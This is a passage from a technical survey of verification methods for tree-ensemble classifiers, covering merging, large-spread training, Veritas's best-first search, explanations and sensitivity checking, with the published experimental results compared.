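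One half of this claim is obvious, since an input that reaches all the leaves lies in every box, and so every pair of boxes overlaps. The other half is false for shapes in general. The conditions x1 > 1, x2 > 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 2 are compatible in pairs, but no input satisfies all three. For axis-aligned boxes, pairwise overlap is enough:

1. Take one feature, and let the boxes have the intervals (l₁, r₁], …, (l_K, r_K]. Two intervals overlap only if each one's lower end is below the other's upper end.
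2. If every pair overlaps, every lower end is below every upper end. The largest lower end, L, is therefore below the smallest upper end, R, and all the intervals contain (L, R].
3. Two boxes overlap only if their intervals overlap on every feature. Applying step 2 to each feature separately gives a range (L, R] per feature, and together these ranges form a box that lies inside all the others.

The region around x is also a box, so the same argument shows that the common point can lie within the region.

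The shared part is itself a box, so a program can replace a whole clique with a single new node. To list all leaf combinations, it compares the leaves of the first two trees, turns each overlapping pair into a node, compares these nodes with the leaves of the third tree, and so on. This procedure stores all the partial combinations at once, whereas VoRF, the forerunner of VoTE, goes through the same combinations one branch at a time.

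### When listing every combination is fast

Chen and colleagues proved that exact verification of K trees, with at most n leaves each and d features, takes

min{O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d)} time.

The first expression counts the number of ways to pick one of n leaves from each of K trees. The second comes from a theorem about graphs of overlapping boxes, which limits the number of largest possible cliques among m boxes in d dimensions to O((2m)^d). Here m is at most Kn.

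When an ensemble uses few features, its inputs can reach few combinations of leaves. A tree with n leaves has n − 1 comparisons, so an ensemble of K such trees has fewer than Kn thresholds. Cutting the range of each of the d features at all of its thresholds gives at most Kn pieces per feature, and therefore at most (Kn)^d cells. All inputs in a cell reach the same leaves, so there are at most as many leaf combinations as cells.

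Kumar's earthquake model has 100 trees with up to 32 leaves each, but only four features. The first expression gives 32^100, or about 10^150, while the second gives 6,400^4, or about 10^15. Counting cells from the model's actual 2,280 comparisons lowers the limit to about 10^11. The second expression doesn't help for digit images, which have 784 features. The proof of NP-completeness still holds, because the ensembles used in it gain both trees and features as the logical puzzle grows.

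Trees with a single comparison are also easy to verify when each feature may change by at most ε. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Stumps and Trees*, credit Andriushchenko and Hein with showing in 2019 that each feature can then be handled separately. The verifier adds up the trees that test the same feature, finds the minimum of each sum within the allowed range, and adds these minimums together. In the three-tree example, this gives the exact minimum of 1.5.

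### Merging a few trees at a time

Most ensembles have too many trees and features for a complete list, so Chen and colleagues merge the trees in stages:

1. Divide the trees into small groups, for instance pairs.
2. Within each group, find every clique that contains one leaf per tree. Replace it with a node that holds the shared box and the sum of the leaf values.
3. Take the lowest sum in each group and add these up. The result is a lower bound on the ensemble's output in the region.
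4. If the bound is too loose, treat each group as if it were a single tree, and repeat from step 1.

A merged group behaves like one larger tree, since its boxes cover the region without overlapping and its output is constant on each of them. The bound is therefore sound for the same reason as the interval bound, which step 3 gives if no trees have been merged. Another round of merging never loosens the bound, and the bound is exact when only one group remains. Merging in groups of two reaches that point in five rounds for 20 trees and eight for 200.

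In the three-tree example, the result depends on which trees are merged first:

| Merged trees | Possible sums of the pair | Lowest value of the other tree | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 3 | −1.5, −1, 2.5, 3 | −1 | −2.5 |

Merging Trees 1 and 2 removes the contradiction over x1 and gives the exact minimum. Trees 2 and 3 test different features, so all their leaves are compatible and merging them gains nothing.

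Merging is a second kind of refinement, and the tree orders that slow it down differ from those that slow down VoTE. In the earlier example, ten small trees replaced Tree 3, and VoTE had to check 4,095 regions if it split on those ten first. In the same order, merging neighbouring pairs creates only 22 nodes and proves the property in one round, because Trees 1 and 2 come last and form a pair. If Tree 1 instead comes first and five small trees separate it from Tree 2, VoTE needs only three regions, since fixing the leaf of Tree 1 also fixes that of Tree 2. Merging in pairs then takes three rounds to put the two trees in one group, which by that point has 128 nodes.

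Merging also has to store the nodes of every group. Two trees with 256 leaves each can form up to 65,536 overlapping pairs, and two such groups can form up to 4.3 billion combinations. In practice the counts are smaller, because the region excludes many leaves from the start and many of the others do not overlap. VoTE can discard a region as soon as a bound settles it. An unfinished merge, however, gives only a bound for the whole region and, as *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* points out, no concrete counterexample.

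Chen and colleagues also tried a tighter way of adding up the groups. The method puts the groups in a row, combines nodes from neighbouring groups only if their boxes overlap, and finds the lowest total in a single pass along the row. In the three-tree example, this gives a bound of 1.5 without any merging, because Trees 1 and 2 are neighbours. If Tree 3 stood between them, the bound would fall back to −2.5.

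### The 2019 experiments

Chen and colleagues tested merging on boosted ensembles trained with XGBoost. They scaled all features to run from 0 to 1 and used binary search to find the largest ε at which they could prove robustness. They compared this bound with the exact smallest change, which they computed with the MILP encoding. Some of their averages per input were:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Exact smallest change | Bound from merging | Time, MILP | Time, merging |
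|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 28 | 300 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.057 | 0.046 | 23 s | 0.6 s |
| Digits, all ten | 784 | 200 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 367 s | 5.1 s |
| Digits, all ten, robust training | 784 | 200 | 0.264 | 0.253 | 615 s | 12.6 s |

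Across nine datasets, the bounds for ordinary models were between 66% and 100% of the exact values. These percentages are approximate for the slowest models, including HIGGS and the ten-digit models, because their MILP figures are averages over 50 inputs instead of 500. Merging was about 3,000 times as fast as MILP on HIGGS, but it found only a lower bound on the distance, while MILP found the exact value. On HIGGS, the tighter way of adding up groups improved the bound from 79% to 82% of the exact value but took 22 seconds instead of 1.3.

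The model in the last row came from a training method that chooses each comparison by how well it works under the worst allowed change to the data. It was as accurate as the ordinary model, at 98%, but its predictions withstood changes 24 times as large on average. Setting ε = 0.2 lets each pixel change by about 51 of 255 grey levels, whereas VoTE's digit experiments allowed a change of one level. At this setting, merging proved that the model classified 78% of the test digits correctly under every allowed change. The other 22% include digits that the model got wrong, digits that an attacker could alter to cause an error, and digits for which the bound was too loose to prove the result.

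The 12.6 seconds per digit cover all ten steps of the binary search, so a check at one chosen ε would be quicker. MILP took about 10 minutes per digit. Chen and colleagues also merged the trees of a 20-tree model in successive rounds, and the bound rose to the exact value.

### Ensembles with widely spaced thresholds

In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara and colleagues use a condition on the trained model to rule out the contradictions that loosen the interval bound. If two trees test the same feature, their thresholds on it must be more than 2ε apart. Thresholds within the same tree can be any distance apart. Calzavara and colleagues call ensembles that meet this condition "large-spread".

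If changing a feature of x by at most ε carries it across a threshold in one tree, that threshold is within ε of the feature's value. Any threshold on the same feature in another tree is more than 2ε from the first, so it is more than ε from the value and out of reach. Each feature can therefore affect at most one tree. An attacker can find the changes that send each tree to its worst reachable leaf separately, then make them all at once because they involve different features. The ensemble can output the sum of the trees' lowest reachable values, so the interval bound is exact.

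The three-tree example violates the condition because Trees 1 and 2 both compare x1 with 5. If Tree 2 compared x1 with 8 instead, the condition would hold for ε = 1. The lower bound on the region would still be −2.5, but an input such as (6, 6) would now reach it, so the property would be false.

Calzavara and colleagues applied this to forests that decide by majority vote. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest input change that makes the tree vote for the wrong class. If fewer than half of the trees have such a change within the limit, the prediction is robust. If more than half do, and each feature has its own limit of ε, an attack exists.

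Other distances need one more step, because the changes that different trees require then count toward the same limit. The verifier sorts the trees by the size of change they require, smallest first, and takes just enough of them to form a majority. It then adds up the sizes of their changes if the limit is on the total change, or takes the square root of the sum of squares if the limit is on the straight-line distance. The prediction is robust if the result exceeds the limit. For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes O(N + m log m) time.

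### Training such a forest, and what it costs

Ordinary training does not produce well-separated thresholds. In the forests that Calzavara and colleagues trained with scikit-learn, no two trees met the separation condition, probably because many trees rely on the same important features and learn the same thresholds for them. Calzavara and colleagues also proved that finding a compatible set of trees of a given size is NP-hard, so selecting one from a trained forest would not be practical.

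Their training program therefore moves thresholds as well as dropping trees. It trains several times as many trees as it needs and starts with a random one. It then repeatedly picks the tree that conflicts with the chosen ones on the fewest features, and pushes conflicting thresholds apart by random amounts until the rule holds. If this takes too many attempts, it discards the tree. To make conflicts rarer, it can divide the features into groups and train part of the forest on each group.

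For 101 trees of depth 6, the results at the largest ε tested on each dataset were:

| Dataset | ε | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust, ordinary | Robust, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Malware | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |

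Here "robust" means both correct and stable. The results are given as ranges where Silva, which checked the ordinary forests, left some inputs undecided after one second. On the images, the large-spread forests gained far more robustness than they lost in accuracy. On web spam, they lost nine points of accuracy and gained one point of robustness, and the trade-off on malware was about the same at ε = 0.005. Calzavara and colleagues found that the large-spread forests for malware relied less on a few numerical features that were important to the ordinary ones.

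The verifier, CARVE, checked the large-spread forest on all the test images of 2s and 6s in 129 seconds, using less than 1 GB of memory. Silva took 22,220 seconds on the ordinary forest, with a limit of two minutes per image, and left some images undecided. Most of the difference probably comes from the models, since each tool checked a different one. With a separate limit on each feature, VoTE's first interval bound would also be exact on a large-spread forest with two classes, so VoTE could prove every robust prediction without splitting. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* states that nobody has designed a training method for low verification time, but large-spread training was designed for that purpose.

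### Boosted ensembles in 2025

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to ensembles that sum their trees' scores. When each feature can change by at most ε, the verifier adds up the worst reachable leaf score from each tree, which takes linear time.

Other distances are harder to handle here than with voting, because the trees no longer count equally. In one of the paper's examples, an input reaches a leaf with the value 0.2. Raising one feature by 5 would take it to a leaf with the value 0.8, while raising another by 1 would take it to a leaf with the value of only 0.3. An attacker who can change the input only by a limited amount has to choose which trees' outputs to change. This is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses the most valuable items that fit within a weight limit.

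The 2024 preprint of the paper proves that the problem is NP-hard when the limit is on the total change. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the whole numbers s₁, …, s_m add up to a target G. Each number becomes a tree with its own feature, which gives sᵢ if the feature exceeds sᵢ and 0 otherwise. All features start at 1/(m + 1), and both the limit on the attacker's total change and the total output needed to change the prediction are G. Crossing a threshold requires a change slightly smaller than sᵢ, but these differences add up to less than 1 across all the trees. A successful attack must therefore use numbers whose sum is at least G and less than G + 1, so their sum is exactly G. Wang and colleagues proved a similar result in 2020 for ensembles of trees with a single comparison.

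The paper claims the same hardness for attackers who may change up to k features by any amount, but the proof has a gap. The proof turns each number s into a tree with s levels, which is not an efficient translation because a ten-digit number needs a tree with billions of levels. The paper's own algorithm is fast in this case. It fills in a table of the largest effect an attacker can have on the first i trees by changing q features, and q never has to exceed the number of features.

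For total or straight-line distance, the algorithm first scales the costs to whole numbers, which can make the table very large. Rounding the costs down and the budget up keeps the table small and the verifier sound, but the verifier then fails to certify some robust predictions.

To train these models, Calzavara and colleagues modified the LightGBM library so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees. With a limit on each feature, the large-spread models were as accurate as ordinary boosted ones on all three datasets. With other distances, their accuracy was up to three percentage points lower. Boosting removed most of the loss seen in 2023. On web spam at ε = 0.0006, accuracy was 97% instead of 85%, and robustness was 96% instead of 82%.

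The time saved varied by dataset. For 500 clothing images at ε = 0.015, the new verifier took 4 seconds, while Silva took 3,448 seconds on an ordinary model of the same size. On digits, Silva was as fast or faster because the ordinary models were easy to verify. The authors also trained models to detect spam accounts and links on Twitter. For every test input, they proved limits on how far the score could move, including when an attacker changes any one feature that is cheap to manipulate. The slowest check took 12 seconds for 63,401 links.

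The developer has to choose ε before training, and the spacing rule becomes more restrictive as ε grows. On a feature that runs from 0 to 1, at most 34 trees can have a threshold when ε is 0.015, and at most three can when ε is 0.2, the value in Chen and colleagues' digit experiment. Models that have to withstand changes that large, and models already trained in the ordinary way, still need a general verifier.

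## Veritas: best-first search with usable bounds at any time

Merging tightens the bound in a few large rounds, and each round can take much longer than the one before. Chen and colleagues call it an anytime algorithm because the bound from the last finished round stays valid if the user stops, but in practice it often stalls after two or three rounds. Laurens Devos, Wannes Meert and Jesse Davis designed Veritas to work in much smaller steps. They described it in a 2020 preprint and published the final version, *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, in 2021. Veritas uses the same graph of overlapping leaves, but it builds leaf combinations one leaf at a time and always extends the combination that could still give the highest output.

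### Searching for the largest output

Veritas treats verification as an optimisation problem, searching for the largest output that any input can produce under given constraints. If an ensemble's output for x is negative, and the largest output for any input within ε of x is also negative, the prediction is robust at ε. For a positive prediction, Veritas searches for the smallest output instead, and the prediction is robust if that output is also positive.

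A search state holds one leaf from each of the first m trees, chosen so that their boxes share at least one input. The shared part is the state's box. The state's score is

f(s) = v₁ + … + v_m + M_{m+1}(s) + … + M_B(s),

where v_b is the value of the leaf chosen from tree b, and M_b(s) is the largest value among those leaves of tree b that overlap the state's box. The search then runs as follows:

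1. Start a list of open states with the empty state, whose box is the whole region of interest.
2. Take the state with the highest score off the list.
3. If it has a leaf from every tree, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, go through the leaves of the next tree. For each leaf that overlaps the state's box, put a new state on the list that includes this leaf. Return to step 2.

This is a form of A*, a standard search algorithm common in route planning. It finds the best solution if the score never underestimates the best output reachable from a state. In any leaf combination that extends the state s, the leaf from each remaining tree b must overlap the box of s, so M_b(s) is at least as large as that leaf's value. Summing over the trees shows that the combination's output cannot exceed f(s).

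Every leaf combination in the region extends one of the open states, so at any moment the highest open score is an upper bound on the output. The bound never gets worse, because adding a leaf shrinks the box and cannot raise the score. Once a state has a leaf from every tree, its score is its actual output. If such a state has the highest open score, no other combination can beat it, so the search has found the maximum.

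In the three-tree example, the empty state has a score of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Adding a leaf of Tree 1 gives two new states. If x1 ≤ 5, Tree 2 can only give −2, so the score is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. If x1 > 5, the score is −1 + 2 + 1 = 2. This step lowers the upper bound from 6 to 2, the true maximum. If the scores use the lowest leaf values instead of the highest, the same step raises the lower bound from −2.5 to 1.5, which proves that the sum stays above 0.

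Constraints can make the search faster because Veritas discards a state, and all its possible extensions, as soon as no input in the state's box satisfies the constraints. For questions about two inputs, a state holds two sequences of leaves, and the search maximises the difference between the two outputs.

### Finding concrete examples early

On a large ensemble, the search may run out of time before any state has a leaf from every tree. With 100 trees, a state with two leaves uses optimistic estimates for the other 98 trees, while a state with 90 leaves uses them for only ten. Conflicts between leaves have usually already lowered the score of the state with 90 leaves, so the search keeps going back to states with few leaves.

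To reach complete states sooner, Veritas can discount the estimate. If g(s) is the sum of the chosen leaf values and h(s) is the estimate for the remaining trees, the discounted score is

g(s) + w · h(s), with w between 0 and 1.

A small w favours states that already have many leaves. The first complete state may not be the best, but any input in its box is a concrete example, and the ensemble's output for that input is a lower bound on the maximum. Veritas can then raise w and continue searching the same list for better examples.

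The paper adds that the maximum is at most 1/w times the output found. If w is 0.5 and the output is 4, the maximum would be at most 8. This rule requires leaf values of zero or more, which the paper does not mention. If the output were −2, the rule would put the maximum at −4 or less, below the output already found. Boosted trees usually have some negative leaves. Adding a constant to all leaves of a tree can make them nonnegative, but the guarantee then applies to the shifted outputs and is weaker. The omission matters little for the experiments, because Devos, Meert and Davis preferred the upper bounds from the undiscounted search and used discounting mainly to find examples.

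In 2024, Devos and colleagues described Veritas as using a different search rule. The search considers all open states whose scores are within a chosen margin of the best and picks among them by a second score, which can favour states with more leaves. The solution it finds is within that margin of the optimum.

### Best-first search and VoTE's depth-first search

Veritas's score for a state equals the upper end of VoTE's interval bound on the same box. Both tools shrink the box by fixing the leaf of one tree after another. But VoTE finishes one part of a split before it starts another, while Veritas, like Silva, can next examine the most promising state anywhere on its list.

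This freedom doesn't help with a yes-or-no question if the property holds. Both tools then have to split every region whose bound still allows a violation, and these are the same regions if both take the trees in the same order. In the earlier example with the ten small trees first, Veritas would create 4,095 states, one for each region that VoTE checks. VoTE would store at most 12 regions at once, while Veritas would finish with 2,048 states on its list.

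Best-first search is more useful when the property fails or when the user wants to know the largest possible output. It first explores the regions where a violation seems most likely, and without discounting it never expands a state whose score is below the true maximum. Its bound also improves steadily, whereas a depth-first search that stops early may have barely improved the overall bound, because large regions it has not reached still have their original loose bounds.

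The longer list did not cause problems in the 2021 robustness experiments. Veritas had a memory limit of 1 GB and never used more than about 150 MB. Merging often failed with 4 GB, so it was given 8 GB.

### The 2020 experiments against merging

The preprint of *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* compared Veritas with merging on boosted models trained with XGBoost. For a digit model with 50 trees of depth 5, each test took a random image and a wrong digit as the target, then used a ten-step binary search to find a distance within which no change to the image could make the model classify it as that digit. The 1,260 searches required 12,600 bound computations, each limited to 10 seconds.

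Veritas gave a tighter bound every time. This led to a better final distance in 15.5% of cases and an equal one in the rest. In 99% of cases, Veritas could also prove that its distance was the best possible by finding an altered image just beyond it.

The speed comparison measured how long Veritas took to reach the best bound that merging ever achieved. By this measure, Veritas was faster than merging in 98% of the computations and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. The measure puts merging at a disadvantage, because merging's last round takes the most time and may improve the bound only slightly. A user who stopped merging after an earlier round would see a smaller difference.

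Another experiment looked for the largest output under random limits on the features, rather than under small changes to an input. It used 2,160 problems for each of four datasets, with 25 to 500 trees of depth 3 to 8 and a time limit of 30 seconds. The share of leaves that were reachable ranged from a tenth in the easiest problems to almost all in the hardest. Veritas gave a better upper bound than merging on every problem and found the exact maximum three to five times as often. It was faster on 98% of the problems (90% for the particle physics dataset Higgs) and more than 1,000 times faster on 15% to 25%.

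Veritas also left a much smaller gap between its upper and lower bounds than merging did, but this is weak evidence about merging. Merging was not designed to give a lower bound on the maximum, so the comparison used the sum of each tree's lowest leaf value. That sum is a lower bound on every output the ensemble can produce, so it is usually far below the maximum.

### The 2021 experiments with exact distances

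The published version replaced these tests with a comparison on seven datasets that also included the exact MILP encoding. The models had as many trees, of the same depth, as in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The bounds below are percentages of the exact smallest change, and the times are averages per input:

| Dataset | Bound, merging | Bound, Veritas | Time, MILP | Time, merging | Time, Veritas |
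|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover types | 56.9% | 99.2% | 37.3 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Clothing images | 86.8% | 90.8% | 85.2 s | 0.3 s | 6.5 s |
| Higgs | 46.3% | 88.1% | 2,640 s | 2.9 s | 1.5 s |
| IJCNN1 | 90.0% | 99.5% | 9.3 s | 2.8 s | 0.3 s |
| Digits, all ten | 83.5% | 85.5% | 30.2 s | 4.3 s | 2.2 s |
| Web spam | 68.5% | 94.7% | 36.2 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 91.7% | 95.1% | 0.7 s | 0.1 s | 1.6 s |

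Veritas gave a better bound than merging on all seven datasets, but the difference was large only on forest cover types, Higgs and web spam. It was about two to nine times faster on four datasets, much less than the 1,000-fold speedups in the preprint. On the clothing images, merging was 25 times faster and its bound was almost as good. Merging's first round removes many impossible leaf combinations with little computation, whereas Veritas has to check the leaves of all remaining trees each time it scores a state.

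Merging did worse here than in Chen and colleagues' tests, where its bounds on ordinary models were at least 66% of the exact values. The models differed because Devos, Meert and Davis had tuned the learning rate.

Merging's running time is also hard to control. On ten inputs from the forest data, merging averaged 0.43 seconds with one setting for the number of rounds and 11 seconds with the next, and it ran out of memory with the one after that. Veritas, by contrast, can stop after any step.

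A MILP solver can stop early too, but its bounds stayed loose until shortly before it found the exact answer. Its runs took 114 hours in total, and stopping each one as soon as the lower bound reached 80% of the upper bound would have saved only 12 minutes. Veritas needed 2.7 hours in total, and 82% of its answers were within 20% of the exact value. MILP was still the better choice for the 1,000-tree model that distinguishes 2s from 6s, where it found exact distances in less time than Veritas needed for a bound. The authors could not explain why this model was so easy for the solver.

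Veritas can also reveal faults in the training data. The authors trained a model to predict whether a football shot scores, then used Veritas to find where outside the penalty area the model rated shots most likely to score. Many of these places were directly in front of the goal, but others were near the corner flags. The data contained 11 shots from within 5 metres of a corner, and 8 of them scored. The people who labelled the matches had probably recorded a kick from there as a shot only if it went in or forced a save, and as a pass or cross otherwise.

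### Why the comparison left out VoTE and Silva

The published paper says it does not test VoTE and Silva because they do not estimate the distance to the nearest altered prediction and only check robustness in the easiest case, such as a change of one grey level in digit images. The preprint also says that VoTE struggles with datasets that have many features.

Neither tool reports a distance, but a comparison was still possible. Both tools take ε as a parameter, as Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani point out. A binary search over ε would therefore give a distance, which is how the study obtained distances from Veritas and merging. Earlier digit experiments had used a value of one grey level, but the tools were not limited to it. The remark about many features fits VoTE's original enumeration better than its refinement loop, which by 2019 had verified whole digit images for forests of 50 trees.

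Veritas might well have won such a comparison. On its model for classifying the ten digits, the smallest change that altered a prediction averaged about 10 grey levels. VoTE and Silva ran out of time on some images even when changes were limited to one grey level, although most of those timeouts were on random forests and Veritas's models were boosted trees.

### Attacks that aim for a particular class

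Comparing classes in pairs can prove that a prediction never changes, but it cannot show whether an attacker can produce one chosen class, because that class may beat each rival on some input without beating all of them on the same input.

In 2024, Devos and colleagues changed Veritas's search so that it considers all classes together. If class 0 is the attacker's target and T_c(x) is the total for class c, the search maximises

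T₀(x) − max(T₁(x), …, T_{C−1}(x)),

which is the target's lead over its strongest rival. To score a state, Veritas computes the highest total that class 0 can still reach and the lowest that each rival can still reach. It then subtracts the largest of the rivals' lowest totals from the total for class 0. The score never underestimates the lead, because the target cannot exceed its highest total and the strongest rival cannot fall below the largest of the lowest ones. A complete state with a positive score contains inputs that the model assigns to class 0. If the best open score falls below zero, no such input exists in the region.

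The experiments compared both methods on 136,000 questions from seven datasets. Each question was whether a small change to a correctly classified input could make the model assign it to a given wrong class. The models were kept small enough to avoid time-outs. On all but a simple synthetic dataset, pairwise checks were inconclusive for 7% to 30% of the questions with boosted ensembles and 9% to 27% with forests. In these cases, the target class could outscore each rival class separately, but none of the inputs found was classified as the target.

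The paper's description of this as robustness checking that gives incorrect results is too broad. The experiment covered only attacks on a chosen class, and an inconclusive check is wrong only if someone reads it as proof that the attack is possible. For boosted digit models, an attack was possible in most of the inconclusive cases. But for forests that recognise letters, 21% of all questions were inconclusive although no attack existed.

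Searching all classes together takes longer for boosted ensembles, because the search has to cover every class's trees instead of two classes' trees at a time. On digits, it averaged 0.84 seconds per question, while the pairwise checks took less than 0.01. In a forest, all classes share the same trees, and the joint search was sometimes faster than the pairwise checks. On letters, for example, it took 0.02 seconds instead of 0.21.

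### Comparisons since 2024

Researchers still use both Veritas and the MILP encoding from 2016. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) ran the two on the same boosted models and random forests, with 10,000 test examples. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, by Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, uses Veritas as a component for checking decision-making policies.

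More recent comparisons concern sensitivity, meaning whether two inputs that differ only in certain features can get different predictions. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, translate this question into linear inequalities over true/false variables and pass them to a specialised solver. With a one-hour limit, their tool solved all five of their benchmarks, in 6 seconds to 20 minutes. Veritas and an SMT-based verifier solved only the two smallest, one with 20 trees of depth 5 and one with 80 trees of depth 4. The SMT-based verifier was about three times as fast as Veritas on both. Veritas ran out of memory on a model with 60 trees of depth 8.

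Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, first found that the original 2016 MILP encoding was slower than Ahmad and colleagues' method. They then optimised the encoding in a tool called SViM, which was about ten times as fast as earlier methods and handled up to 800 trees of depth 8.

Varshney and colleagues still call Veritas the state of the art for robustness around a given input. A verifier that knows one input can discard most leaves before it starts, whereas in a sensitivity question both inputs can lie anywhere. For exact distances, the 2021 results suggest using MILP where the solver finishes quickly, and Veritas where a close bound is enough. VoTE uses less memory for yes-or-no questions, but none of these studies compared its speed with that of Veritas.

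## Beyond robustness around one input: explanations, image changes, sensitivity and fairness

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a small change to a given input alters its prediction, so the search covered only a small box. Other properties require searching much larger boxes or sets of inputs that are not boxes, or comparing two or three inputs that may lie anywhere in the input space.

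### Explanations that guarantee a prediction

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan to someone with a low income, little education, no criminal record and some missed payments. Törnblom and colleagues define a valid explanation as a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. In their version of this example, little education and missed payments are enough to guarantee the refusal, so the model would still refuse the loan after a pay rise.

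An explanation is minimal if dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A minimum explanation is a minimal one with the fewest features, or with the lowest total weight if features the reader would not understand are given higher weights.

To test an explanation, the verifier starts from a box in which the explaining features keep their exact values and all others range over their whole domain. The explanation is valid if the prediction is the same throughout the box. VoTE can check this with its existing refinement loop by changing only the starting box. Each additional free feature makes more leaves reachable, so short explanations should generally be harder to check than long ones.

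Finding one minimal explanation takes one check per feature. The procedure starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one by one, keeping a feature free if the prediction still holds. The order affects which minimal explanation it finds. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that returns "true" if x1 and x2 are both at most 0, or if x3 is at most 0. For the input (0, 0, 0), trying the features in the order x1, x2, x3 leaves only x3 fixed. Trying x3 first leaves both x1 and x2 fixed, which is also minimal but longer.

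A search for the cheapest explanation could have to consider every subset of the features. An existing algorithm called MARCO avoids testing most of them. A SAT solver proposes a set of features to free, and the verifier tests it:

- If the prediction holds, MARCO frees more features until it can free no others. The features still fixed form a minimal explanation, and MARCO rules out every smaller set of free features.
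- If the prediction can change, MARCO shrinks the set to a smallest one that still allows a change, and rules out every larger set.

Törnblom and colleagues adapted MARCO to return a single minimum explanation, which was about twice as fast as listing all the minimal ones. The faster verifier gave a much larger speedup, computing minimal explanations 2,400 times as fast as the best existing method in a case study from earlier work. Some predictions had more than 100,000 minimal explanations. Only a small portion of these were also minimum, and those were much shorter, so stopping at the first minimal explanation can give a needlessly long one.

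### Rotated and relit images

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani (2023), in *Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles against Real-World Composite Geometric Perturbations*, used VoTE to check tree ensembles on images that are rotated, scaled or shifted while the lighting also changes. Turning an image slightly can change a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white, so only a large ε would cover these changes, and it would also allow every other pixel to change as much.

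Their method gives each pixel its own interval:

1. It applies the rotation in steps and records the pixel's value at each step.
2. It takes the lowest and highest of these values.
3. It lowers the first by the largest allowed darkening and raises the second by the largest allowed brightening.

If a pixel takes the values 6, 2, 3, 1 and 4 and can be darkened or brightened by one unit, its interval is 0 to 7. The intervals for all pixels form a box, which VoTE checks with a new property checker.

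This box is a loose abstraction of the real set of images. A rotation's single angle determines all the pixels together, but the box lets each pixel vary independently, so it contains many images that no rotation could produce. VoTE's loop can make the output bound exact on the box but cannot remove these images, so a counterexample may be spurious. Dividing the angles into narrower ranges, with a separate box for each, would exclude many of these images.

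The steps could also make an interval too narrow, because a thin line could pass over a pixel between two recorded angles and give it a value outside the interval. A proof then covers the recorded angles but not necessarily those in between. DeepG, a verifier for neural networks that Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani discuss, combines sampling with an optimisation step to find its bounds.

The paper tested digit and character recognition models trained partly on altered images, and concluded that even these could not handle the combined changes. Because the boxes contain impossible images, the share of images that fail the check is an upper limit on the share that a real combination of rotation and lighting change could affect at the recorded angles. The method also inherits VoTE's difficulty with large ensembles, and wide pixel intervals make more leaves reachable than a change of one grey level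 does.

### Sensitivity: comparing two unknown inputs

A model is sensitive to a set of features F if two inputs can agree on every feature outside F but get different predictions. For example, a model is sensitive to race if changing only a person's race can change the decision. Ahmad and colleagues note that this is one of several competing definitions of unfairness.

They also add a margin p to exclude predictions close to the boundary. The model must give one input a probability of at least 0.5 + p and the other at most 0.5 − p. In their example, a model recommends television shows. Changing one feature moves the total from −1.1 to 0.7, or from a probability of 25% to 67%. Changing another moves the total from 10.1 to −9.9, or from near-certain approval to near-certain rejection. With p = 0.4, only the second change counts.

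As with other questions about two inputs, the usual approach is to add a second copy of the ensemble. The copies share the features outside F, so a pair of inputs has one value for each shared feature and two for each feature in F. If F contains one of 28 features, 29 numbers describe the pair. Every leaf is still a box in this larger space, so interval bounds, merging and best-first search remain sound.

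The search is harder because there is no known input to narrow it down, so almost every leaf can matter. It is also harder because an ensemble with N leaf combinations can have up to N² pairs of them.

The question also differs in kind. To prove robustness, a verifier only needs the lowest or highest total. For sensitivity, the shared features must bring the total close enough to zero for the features in F to tip it over. Varshney and colleagues proved that this is NP-hard even if every tree has a single comparison and F contains one feature. Like the hardness proof for large-spread boosted ensembles, theirs starts from the subset-sum problem, here with whole numbers u₁, …, u_n and a target k:

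- Each number becomes a tree that gives uᵢ if its own feature is 1, and 0 otherwise.
- One more tree tests the feature in F and gives either −k − 0.5 or −k + 0.5.

Changing the feature in F flips the sign only if the sum of the selected numbers is strictly between k − 0.5 and k + 0.5, which means it is exactly k because the numbers are whole. Checking robustness at ε, by contrast, is easy for such trees. Checking sensitivity is also easy if the number of features outside F is bounded, because a program can then list all the totals they can produce.

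Ahmad and colleagues had earlier proved hardness for trees of depth 3. They also remark that the problem stays NP-hard for a fixed number of trees of growing depth, but this can't be right for trees written out leaf by leaf, unless P = NP. K trees with n leaves each have at most n^(2K) pairs of leaf combinations, so for a fixed K a program can check them all in polynomial time.

To write its inequalities over true/false variables, their tool, SensPB, multiplies the leaf values by a chosen precision factor and rounds them to whole numbers. The rounding always errs towards reporting a violation, so the answer "not sensitive" is reliable, but a reported pair may fall slightly short of the margin. In the experiments, the error was only about 0.1 and the totals had to be at least 0.62 from zero, so the two inputs in every reported pair still had different predictions.

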